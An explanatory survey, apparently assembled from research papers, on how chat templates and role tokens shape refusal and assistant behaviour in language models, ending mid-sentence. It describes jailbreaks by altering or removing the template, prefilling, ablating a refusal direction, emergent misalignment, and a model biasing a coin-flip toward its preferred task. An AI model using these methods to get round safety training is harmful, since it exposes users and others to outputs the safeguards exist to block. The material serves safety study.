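# Chat templates and role tokens as cues for assistant behavior in language models

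## What a chat template is and how training uses it

A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that turns a conversation into one sequence of text for a language model to continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT show users a separate box for each speaker, but the underlying software joins the messages into a single sequence, with markers for where each message starts and ends and whose it is. The model then generates what comes next. Developers use text in this format for almost all of the training that teaches models to be helpful, refuse dangerous requests and describe themselves as AI assistants, so those habits may depend on the format to some degree.

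The sequence is made up of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." in the sample output of OpenAI's guide to its gpt-oss models is eight tokens long, and both 2s have the number 17. Given a sequence, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the network on a huge body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

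A model that has had only this training is a base model. If asked for the capital of France, it may well produce more questions, about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, which also compares outputs from two real models. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat-tuned model (a base model trained further on conversations), gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

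A chat is still just a sequence of tokens, and a language model continues that sequence whether or not it has been chat-tuned. This is the main point of *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the openly released models.

### One question in two formats

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" In plain format, the model receives those words and nothing else, apart from a token that some models require at the start of any text. Under a template in the style of ChatML (Chat Markup Language, an early OpenAI attempt at a standard), the same question arrives with wrapping around it:

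| Order | What stands in the sequence | Name of the part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a marker that opens a turn | turn marker |
| 2 | the word "user" and a line break | role token |
| 3 | What is the capital of France? | message |
| 4 | a marker that closes the turn, and a line break | end-of-turn token |
| 5 | the marker that opens a turn, again | first half of the assistant header |
| 6 | the word "assistant" and a line break | role token, second half of the assistant header |

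As a formula, a single-turn prompt is

turn start + user role + message + turn end + turn start + assistant role

and the model's reply begins right after the last item. The person typing supplies only the third row. The template itself is a short program, stored alongside the model's vocabulary, that loops over a list of messages and prints the wrapping around each.

The turn markers are usually special tokens, each with its own number and never split into pieces. In gpt-oss, the opening marker is token 200006. The word "assistant" after it is token 173781, which is not among the seven special tokens OpenAI lists. ChatML also writes the role as ordinary text. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* points out that any string can therefore serve as a role, which is useful to researchers who want to give the turn to a speaker other than the assistant.

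Other model families mark the same roles differently. Llama 3.2 puts the role name between two header markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses user messages in a pair of instruction tags and has no assistant header, while Zephyr-7B labels both speakers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment on role labels, records the exact markers for each model it tests because a result that holds across such different formats is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. Hugging Face advises anyone running a chat-tuned model to match its training format exactly, including whitespace, and warns of worse performance otherwise.

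In at least some models, the markers get their meaning entirely from the later stages of training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes new tokens for the assistant's turn, reasoning and tool calls whose internal vectors were set at random and not updated during pretraining. In the larger model, M.1, these random vectors fitted the rest of the network so badly that training became unstable. The developers then started each marker's vector at the average of the vectors for the fragments of its name, and ran 100 warm-up steps training only the layers that map tokens in and out. However, *DUET* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that the Qwen3 base models ship with a chat template, so a base model does not always lack one.

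### The assistant header and the template region

Without the last two rows of the table, the sequence ends where the user's message ends, and nothing in it determines who speaks next. More words from the user would be a plausible continuation. Hugging Face warns that without the assistant header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The header removes the ambiguity because only the assistant's text can follow it. Mistral and the older Llama models don't need one because the assistant's words always directly follow the tag that closes the user's message, so that tag also marks the start of the reply.

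Software can also write the first words of the assistant's turn in the template and leave off the end-of-turn token, so that the model continues from there. Developers use this technique, called prefilling, for harmless purposes such as making the model answer in a specific data format.

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong et al., 2025) uses the term "template region" for the tokens between the end of the user's message and the first word of the reply. In the ChatML-style example, these are the end-of-turn marker, a line break, the turn-start marker, the word "assistant" and another line break. They are identical for every request, but the network's computations at them vary because each position draws on everything earlier in the sequence. The region also comes immediately before the first word of the reply, so it is an obvious place to look for what determines whether the model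 answers or refuses.

### Which tokens the training counts

Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three use conversations formatted with a chat template.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss from pretraining (the loss is the quantity that training pushes down) and adds a mask. Write x_t for the token at position t, p for the probability that the network gives it after all the earlier tokens, and m_t for a switch that is 1 where a token counts and 0 where it does not:

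L = −Σ_t m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

In pretraining, every token counts toward the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, usually only tokens in the assistant's turns do. In the France example, these are the tokens of the reply, "The capital of France is Paris.", and normally the marker that closes it. The question, the user role and the header remain in the input and influence the predictions, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Developers do this because they want the model to write good replies and don't need it to predict what users will type.

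When a conversation has several assistant turns, some developers compute the loss only on the final one and mask everything before it. They may split the conversation into several examples so that each reply is the final turn of one example. Others compute the loss on every assistant turn and mask only the user's turns.

Lambert's exercise fine-tunes OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model, on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 conversations written by people, and prints the model's replies to fixed prompts every 50 steps. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and stops cleanly.

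Preference tuning works on whole replies. People or other models compare two replies, y_1 and y_2, to the same prompt x, and a reward model r learns scores that reproduce their choices. In the standard version the probability that a judge prefers the first reply is

P(y_1 > y_2 | x) = σ(r(y_1 | x) − r(y_2 | x))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then shifts the chat model toward high-scoring replies. The prompt is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so the comparison only ever concerns what the assistant wrote.

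Reinforcement learning with checkable answers follows the same pattern. In *DUET*, every training and evaluation prompt is a single user message formatted with the model's own template. It has no system message and ends with the assistant header. A program then extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with the correct one.

Chat training therefore teaches a model to refuse and to describe itself in one position of one format, after an assistant header and in reply to a turn labeled as the user's. Developers rarely train a refusal in the middle of a news article or in a user's own message. Training a trait in one position doesn't prove that it stays there, and much of what base models learn in pretraining turns up in every kind of text.

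### More roles, and blocks for reasoning

The three traditional roles are system, user and assistant. The system message comes first and holds instructions that the user doesn't write and usually doesn't see. Templates from 2025 and 2026 do much more than this.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its Harmony format, which has five roles. When instructions conflict, the system role takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message carries what most people call the system prompt. The system message holds the date, the reasoning effort and a fixed statement of identity, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." A tool message returns the result of a program that the model called, such as a weather lookup, and uses the tool's name as its role. OpenAI says gpt-oss will not work correctly without this format.

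Harmony also splits the assistant's output into channels. For "What is 2 + 2?" the model first writes a line of reasoning in a channel named "analysis" and closes it. It then writes a new assistant header and gives the answer in a channel named "final". A third channel, "commentary", mostly carries tool calls. OpenAI warns developers not to show the analysis channel to users because it did not train the model's reasoning there to the same safety standards as its answers in the final channel.

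Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can reason before replying in a thinking block, a part of the assistant's turn between an opening and a closing tag. To turn thinking off, the template writes an empty block right after the assistant header, and the model goes straight to its answer. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) contrasts this with QwQ, an earlier model whose template always wrote the opening tag and so forced reasoning in every conversation. Qwen3's template also deletes thinking blocks from before the latest genuine user message and keeps those that follow it.

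The switch works because the developers trained the model to respond to it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, with an empty thinking block kept in the assistant's reply in the examples without. The developers also put short flags for either mode in the user or system message, but left the flag out of some thinking examples so that thinking would be the default. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the flagship models through fine-tuning and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs or probabilities). A few fixed tokens in the template region can therefore turn a complex behavior on or off if training has paired the two often enough.

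Templates also add default text. Qwen2.5's template inserted "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." whenever a conversation had no system message. Qwen3's template inserts nothing, and Hugging Face reports that the model still names its maker correctly when asked, so that self-description must come from the weights. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) catalogs how newer models differ in this respect. Granite 4.2 opens with an empty system turn if the developer provides no system message, while Apertus opens with a default message that includes the date. With thinking on, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B put the developer's system text in the same turn as the reasoning setting. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template and uses a separate program to encode prompts.

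Removing Qwen2.5's chat template also removes a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. This complicates any experiment that removes the template, because a change in behavior could come from the missing markers or from the missing sentence. A careful design has to separate the two.

### Attack success rate

Studies of refusal mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a stated scorer. The rate depends heavily on the scorer. Two methods are common. The one that takes less compute searches the reply for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help, and counts a success when it finds none. The other gives the reply to a judge model, either a classifier built to detect harmful text or a general chat model with written grading instructions.

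Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to test their safety. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. To judge the results, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used chat models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human labels, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm.

They then ran eight scorers on identical outputs. The main comparison used 1,040 replies from two older Llama chat models under one automated attack, and the first author labeled every reply by hand. She found 48 successes. Phrase matching missed seven of those and added 27 that she had rejected, for a total of 68. Across scorers and models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the hand labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The best scorer, a chat model with explicit criteria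 and a yes-or-no output, reached an agreement of 0.81 with the hand labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The worst, OpenAI's moderation classifier, reached 0.21. Two classifiers disagreed about which model was easier to attack, though the hand labels showed almost no difference. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one annotator's labels are a reference point and not ground truth, but the spread between scorers doesn't depend on her labels.

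Very large effects are more likely than small ones to appear whichever scorer is used. A second attack, which edits the network's internal state, did far better than the first under all eight scorers, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

Phrase matching counts any reply without a refusal as a successful attack, which makes it especially unreliable when the template is missing. In one example from the paper, a model asked for fake news replies with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and notes that the story is false, and a phrase matcher scores this as a success. A chat-tuned model in plain format may cause a similar error by accident. It may add to the request, drift into an unrelated passage or list further questions, and a phrase matcher would count each of these as harmful compliance because none contains an apology. A high attack success rate in plain format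 is therefore weak evidence of harmful compliance until a judge has checked whether the text answers the request.

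## Theory: what it would mean for alignment to depend on the template

Developers train refusal, helpfulness and self-description almost entirely on replies that follow an assistant header. We can't infer from this alone how a model will behave when the header is missing, and the three main hypotheses make different predictions.

Under the global-trait hypothesis, chat training changes the model's behavior on any text. A model that refuses in a chat to explain how to make a poison will also refuse to continue a manual on making one, and removing the template makes little difference.

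Under the gate hypothesis, training ties the trait to the template's tokens, so the model acts as an assistant when those tokens are present and otherwise continues the text as its base model would have. Qwen3's thinking switch works roughly like this.

Under the evidence hypothesis, the network continues a text as its likely author would, and the template is very strong evidence that the author is an AI assistant. Other evidence about the author should therefore also affect the network's behavior. Without the template, a transcript that labels its speakers in ordinary words should still produce much of the assistant behavior. Strong signs of a different author should stop that behavior even when the template is intact.

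| Test | Global trait | Gate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned model, plain format | trait stays | trait disappears | trait weakens, by an amount that depends on the text |
| Chat-tuned model, speakers labeled in ordinary words | trait stays | trait still missing | trait largely returns |
| Chat-tuned model, template in place, text suggests another author | trait stays | trait stays | trait weakens |
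| Base model, template added | no trait | no trait | some of the trait appears |

A real model could mix these cases. For example, its refusal to help with weapons might be global, while its habit of offering further help at the end of a reply is gated.

The evidence hypothesis is the hardest to refute because it can predict the same results as the other two. If the assistant is a very unlikely author without the header and a near-certain one with it, the header looks like a gate. If training made the assistant a likely author of nearly everything, alignment looks like a global trait. Experiments that swap one cue for another are therefore more informative than experiments that only remove the template.

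### Why the training loss does not settle it

Write D for the contexts that chat training covers, which are conversations in the template up to some point in an assistant's turn. Take two networks, p and q, that give the same probabilities in all of these contexts:

if p(x | s) = q(x | s) for every context s in D, then L(p) = L(q)

The two losses are equal whatever the networks do with a newspaper article. Network p might decline to continue an article that starts explaining how to make a poison, while q carries on writing, and the training procedure would not favor either. The same is true of preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which score only replies given in the template.

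What a model does outside D depends on which of the many equally good solutions training reaches from the base model. There are plausible arguments both for and against the trained behavior carrying over to text without the template. All text passes through the same weights, so a change made for chats will affect other text unless the network learns to restrict it, and the loss does not reward it for doing so. On the other hand, the template's tokens appear in every training example, so they are a perfectly reliable cue during training, and the network can rely on them without increasing the loss. Neither argument is strong enough to predict the outcome for a particular trait in a particular model.

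Developers could write a loss that does constrain behavior outside chats. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described one called context distillation:

L(θ) = D_KL( p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is a fixed prompt containing helpful conversations, p_0 is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The text X comes from a large general corpus, such as the pretraining data. The model in training therefore learns to predict ordinary text as though the helpful conversations came before it. The masked loss of supervised fine-tuning has no such term.

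### Splitting the change into two parts

Let R be the rate of some behavior, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The total change between a base model used in plain format and a chat-tuned model used with its template is

T = R(chat-tuned, template) − R(base, plain)

which splits into

W = R(chat-tuned, plain) − R(base, plain)

G = R(chat-tuned, template) − R(chat-tuned, plain)

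W is the change that the new weights produce without the template, and G is the further change when the template is added. The chat-tuned model's rate in plain format is added in W and subtracted in G, so it cancels and the total change T always equals W + G. The ratio G/T is the share of the total change that disappears when the template is removed. It is near 0 for a global trait and near 1 for a gated one.

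Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests in plain format, and its chat-tuned version refuses 35% in plain format and 95% with the template. (These numbers are invented.) Then T is 90 points, W is 30, G is 60 and G/T is 0.67. A tester who runs the chat-tuned model only with its template sees the 95% but can't tell how much of it depends on the template. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models talk about themselves, makes this point about self-reports, which change with the template while the weights stay the same.

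The ratio G/T can mislead when T is small, because a little noise in any of the rates then changes it greatly. It can also mislead when W and G have opposite signs, because it then falls outside the range from 0 to 1 and can't be read as a share. For example, if a base model claims to have feelings in 20% of its answers, and the chat-tuned model does so in 30% of answers in plain format and 2% with the template, then W is +10 points, G is −28, T is −18, and G/T is about 1.6. In both cases, only the separate rates are worth reporting.

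G/T also depends on the test questions. A model might refuse the most blatant requests in every format but borderline ones only with the template, in which case G/T would be near 0 for the blatant requests and near 1 for the borderline ones. A scorer such as phrase matching can miss refusals mainly in plain format, which lowers the measured refusal rate there and inflates G. If the template inserts a default system message, as Qwen2.5's does, G includes the effect of that message.

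#### The fourth cell

The three rates above leave out a combination, the base model with the template. Without it, nobody can tell whether G comes from something the network learned in chat training or from the template's effect as ordinary text. A base model has read interviews, help forums and scripts, and a layout with labeled speakers may already make it more likely to write like a helper. So G splits again:

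G = [R(base, template) − R(base, plain)] + I

The bracketed term is the template's effect on a model with no chat training. The interaction term, I, is the extra effect the template has because of chat training.

In the refusal example, if the base model with the template still refuses 5% of requests, the bracket is zero and all 60 points of G are a learned response to the format, as the gate hypothesis predicts. If it refuses 45% instead, the bracket is 40 points and I is only 20, so most of G was available before chat training. G/T is 0.67 in both cases.

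The fourth cell also shows that the split depends on the order of the steps. W and G measure the effects of adding chat training first and the template second. If the template is added first instead, and the base model with the template refuses 5%, the template adds nothing and chat training adds all 90 points. The template's share is then zero rather than 0.67, on the same data. G/T therefore measures how much of a trait is lost when the template is removed, but not how much of it the template is responsible for.

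The fourth cell is hard to fill in practice. Some base models have never seen the template's markers, as in Laguna's pretraining, where the markers were random vectors, so their response to the markers is noise. Askell and colleagues left unprompted base models out of their comparison because these would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop where they should. Labeling the speakers with ordinary words that the base model knows can avoid this problem, but it changes the template.

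Recent base models raise a different problem. Their training data includes a lot of text about chatbots, so they probably behave differently from a network trained without any text about AI assistants.

### The assistant as a character

The evidence hypothesis grew out of work that treats the assistant as a character that a language model writes. In an early experiment, Askell and colleagues prompted base models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the conversations quickly, before building any tests, and none showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

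They then gave the models roughly 200 queries, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply they favored. With the prompt, the models chose the better reply more often, and the gain extended to the questions about harm, especially in larger models. The prompted models also often avoided harmful behavior in conversation. A natural explanation is that the models inferred a type of person from the examples, and that a polite and careful helper wouldn't assist with a crime.

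This is good evidence that a base model can take on assistant-like traits without chat training. It is weaker evidence about templates, because the prompt supplied 14 demonstrations along with the speaker labels, and a version with a single conversation seemed to do worse with human raters. The main test also measured choices between two prepared replies, not refusal rates.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explained the inference theoretically and demonstrated it in a toy experiment. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by one author, and trained a small network to predict them without author labels.

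The encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent, but each article the network generated matched a single type of author. Of these articles, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the type that believes everything. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output was consistent with that type. He concluded that beliefs belong to the author the network is modeling at a given moment, not to the network as a whole.

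In these terms, a role token labels the writer, so the model has much less to infer from the text itself. But real text is much messier than the toy encyclopedia, and Andreas grants that real models don't infer who wrote a text so cleanly.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots. They called the model that generates text a "simulator" and the characters it generates "simulacra", terms they took from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. On their account, a model starts with a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the text grows.

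"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot's character to the hidden object in a game of 20 questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then regenerates the reply that reveals the answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never picked one. Similarly, a few lines at the top of a conversation only begin to define the assistant, and later turns can extend or overwrite the character.

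The three writers, who were discussing base models, also rejected the idea that when a chatbot starts issuing threats, it reveals what the underlying model is really like. In their view, a base model has no authentic voice to reveal. So under the gate hypothesis, if removing the template brings back the base model's behavior, it brings back the ability to continue any kind of text, not a hidden personality.

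### The persona selection model and its critics

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, extended the view to chat-tuned models. Its writers say the idea is not original and name Andreas, janus and Shanahan among their forerunners. In their account, a network learns in pretraining to write a huge range of characters. Each later training example, an input x with a reply y, is then evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Traits that would lead a character to answer x with y become more likely, and conflicting traits less likely. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation narrows further.

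Bayes' rule makes the role of the template explicit. For a text s, compare the assistant with some other author:

P(assistant | s) / P(other | s) = [P(assistant) / P(other)] × [P(s | assistant) / P(s | other)]

The first factor on the right is the odds that the assistant is the author before any text arrives, and the second is the strength of the evidence in the text. Suppose the first factor is 1 to 1,000 and the template favors the assistant by a million to one. The odds become 1,000 to 1 for the assistant. If the rest of the text favors another author by 10,000 to 1, the odds fall to 1 to 10, even though the template is still in place. Chat training can raise the first factor, which would appear in W, or strengthen the response to the template, which would appear in G. It can also change what the assistant does once it is the likely author. This is an idealization, and Marks and colleagues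 themselves think that a strict version, in which fine-tuning amounts to conditioning the base model's predictions on new evidence, is somewhat too strong for the data.

Two of their examples fit the evidence hypothesis. Given a plain request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as a field in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. Inside the chat format, when the user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued what looked like a Python script for calling Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's format labels the speakers with ordinary words that also appear in such scripts, so the model took the ambiguous text for code. If the chat format were a strict gate, the model would have stayed in the assistant role. These are single cases, however, and the second depends on a quirk of Anthropic's format.

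Experiments on ordinary documents also support the theory. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, so facts learned as plain text can evidently shape a character's behavior. Marks and colleagues also report that the Assistant Axis, a direction in the network's internal state linked to the assistant, already exists in base models.

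The main objection to the theory is that it can too easily explain opposite results. One of its best-known cases is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious. A reader of the forum version, *the persona selection model*, replied that the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. One of the authors answered that the training examples were too egregious to pass as carelessness and that the right comparison is with the same model before training. He also pointed to a model trained on outdated bird names that then claimed the United States has 38 states. The reader admitted that the bird result was harder to explain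 away but held that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations after the fact.

The claim that the template is evidence can be tested only if someone says beforehand how strong that evidence is, for example by predicting how much speaker labels in ordinary words will restore refusals.

Another reader doubted that the distinction between the model and the Assistant will survive large amounts of reinforcement learning, which may turn the character into something unlike anyone in the pretraining text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post, similarly argues that thinking in terms of personas explains only part of what AI systems do today, and that this gap will remain in later systems. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior the character explains. They also cite evidence that chat training creates few new internal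 features, under 1% in one study, and that these often relate to refusal or to the template's tokens. If the template acts as a gate, one would expect new features tied to its tokens, so the character view and the gate hypothesis may each be right about part of the network.

### What "a disposition of the network" leaves open

Refusal can be a disposition of the network even if it depends on the chat format. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, and the format can be one of those conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile because it breaks when struck, and it is just as fragile if nothing ever strikes it.

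If a network refuses only after an assistant header, that conditional tendency is still a disposition of the network, because its weights produce the refusal when the header triggers it. Gated and global traits are both dispositions, but a gated trait appears under a narrower range of conditions.

A fair objection is that the word then applies too easily, since any response to any odd string would count. This is a reason to ask how wide a range of inputs the trait appears under, and whether that range covers the cases where safety matters.

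How much this dependence matters varies with how people use the model. In a hosted chat service, the company's software writes the template around every message and the user can't remove it. Making refusals depend on the template does little harm there, and the greater danger is text inside the template that draws the model out of the assistant role. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it in any format, so refusals that depend on the template protect much less. An agent that works for hours has its template throughout, but most of the text in its context may be files, tool results and messages from other programs rather than the assistant's own words.

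Extending assistant behavior to more contexts isn't always better. A model that behaves as a cautious assistant in every kind of text would be bad at writing a villain's dialogue, and Shanahan and colleagues note that safety training can reduce a model's creativity.

Width can also vary between traits in one model. Claude models mostly continue plain text as a base model would, but Marks and colleagues found exceptions. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message, which it is not trained to do. The message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and stopped just before the result. In the example they print, the model gave the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favored the preferred outcome,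 while its base model stayed near 50%. In a second test, the model received the opening lines of a document about producing a biological weapon, with no dialogue format, and always changed the subject.

The coin flips are the stronger evidence because they include the base model. Marks and colleagues give no base-model result for the weapon document, so W cannot be calculated for it, and some of the effect could predate chat training. One of several explanations they offer for such cases is that the assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes. Such leakage would make some traits partly global even if training had aimed them at one character in one format.

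## Behavioral tests of refusal without the template or partway through a reply

The simplest test of how much refusal depends on the template is to send a chat-tuned model the same harmful requests with and without the template. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that eight aligned models complied with far more harmful requests when the input departed from the expected format. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) found that the template made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer and Qwen3-4B less safe.

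Taken at face value, these results rule out a purely global trait in several models. They also count against a simple gate, which would have made the Qwen model safer with its template than without it. But both results depend on comparing outputs from two formats, which is harder than it looks.

### Why the two formats are hard to compare

In plain format, a model may neither answer nor refuse. When Kim, Park and Choi gave complete harmful questions to the base model Llama-3.1-8B, it ended the text almost immediately and wrote nothing of substance. Its attack success rate was 0%, the best possible score, even though it had no chat training. A matcher that looks for refusal phrases would have counted the same empty outputs as successful attacks.

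Scoring methods differ most in their results when the outputs are strange. Jiang and colleagues scored every reply twice, once by looking for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize harmful content. For Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, the attack success rate in one altered format was 90.6% by phrase matching and 40.4% by Llama Guard 2. More than half of the apparent successes were therefore replies that contained no stock refusal phrase but that Llama Guard 2 did not classify as harmful. The format still had a large effect, since the rate measured by Llama Guard 2 was 3.7% with the proper template.

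Kim, Park and Choi had four judges score the same set of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Human raters put the success rate at 24.8%, two chat models at 27.1% and 32.9%, and OpenAI's moderation service at 5.7%. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) used large collections of replies that already had safety labels. Most safe text isn't a refusal, and in one of these collections, BeaverTails, 5.1% of the safe replies and 0.6% of the unsafe ones opened with a refusal phrase. Sorting replies by that feature alone gave a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

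Some of the change can also come from the system message. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusal, found that adding a system prompt cut compliance with unsafe instructions by 2 to 16%, whether the prompt stressed safety or only helpfulness. A test that strips the whole template from Qwen2.5 also removes the system message and its effect on refusal.

Researchers can change the format freely only on models they run themselves. Most of those in these studies have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and effects on models this small may not carry over to larger ones with heavier safety training. Jiang and colleagues could not alter the format for Gemini or Claude, whose services don't allow it, so their evidence on altered formats comes from four open models and GPT-3.5. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that the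 effect of removing role markers or the whole template varied from model to model.

The template clearly affects refusal in some models, but nobody has established by how much, and in at least one model the effect is the opposite of what was expected.

### Base models that already refuse

The comparison so far does not include the base model's behavior. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat-tuned versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat-tuned models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

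None of these rates was measured in plain format. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small base model, worked with its chat template unchanged. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense under its own template, so the researchers changed the role name and added colons. LLaMA 1 7B got ordinary speaker labels. The 48% rate therefore roughly corresponds to the fourth cell in the last section, the base model with something like a template. Chat training added about 42 points in a similar format. Without a plain-format run, we can't tell how many of the 48 points came from the labels.

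Kissane and colleagues scored refusals by their opening phrases and checked the scoring by reading outputs. They warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output a lot, and that the exact rates deserve little weight.

One possible source of these refusals is ChatGPT text that leaked into later training data. Kissane and colleagues therefore included LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat-tuned version gave long moral explanations. The base model sometimes claimed not to understand the request or not to be capable of it, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal".

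To study the mechanism, they also computed an activation direction in each model, the average difference in internal state between harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusal in the Qwen and Gemma base models, and a direction taken from the chat-tuned model worked on its base model too. In these two, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, so chat training may have created a new one.

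Commenters on the post pointed out that some of these "base" models may not be base models in the usual sense. According to its developers, Qwen2's pretraining data included multi-task instruction data and text synthesized by earlier Qwen models, and Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its corpus. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation. One commenter then tried Pythia 12B, an older model whose training data is public. With the labels "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of harmful requests. Adding a sentence that described a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers raised this to 100%, though many of these were incompetent refusals.

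This is the best support so far for the evidence hypothesis. Pythia had no chat training that could have tied refusal to any marker, yet a description of the speaker was enough to change its behavior. Another participant suggested that a base model would expect a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant", which is easy to test. The Pythia test's weakness is that a model that answers every request by saying it doesn't understand would also score 100%, and the test had no harmless requests for comparison.

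Newer base models vary widely:

| Base models | Share of harmful requests refused | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, ordinary speaker labels | 13% | a participant in the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too* |
| Several pretrained-only models | 15% to 48% | *SafeEvo* (2026) |
| A Ministral model | 29.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) |
| A LLaMA model | 47.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
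| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, average | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| A Qwen model | 97.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

The requests and scorers differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. For the Qwen model in the last row, chat training could raise the refusal rate by at most 2.5 points, so a high refusal rate in the chat-tuned version would not show what chat training or the template did.

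*SafeEvo* also extracted a circuit from each base model containing under 1% of the model's parameters. Each circuit refused every harmful request in a new test set when run by itself. This suggests that the ability to refuse is present before chat training, although a circuit that refused all requests, harmful or not, would score the same on this test.

Developers can also deliberately build safety into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models whose pretraining regularly included reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 9.9% on a set of harmful texts to complete, while the two models with reflections had rates of 2.9% and 1.0%. For models like these, a test that assumes the base model has no safety behavior will wrongly attribute refusals learned in pretraining to chat training or the template.

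### Shallow alignment

The tests so far change the format around the request. Other studies keep the template and examine which part of the assistant's turn refusal depends on. The first of these, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), called the safety of current models "shallow", meaning that chat training changes the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply.

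To measure this, they took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. At each position k in the answer they compared the next-token probabilities of the chat-tuned model with those of its base model:

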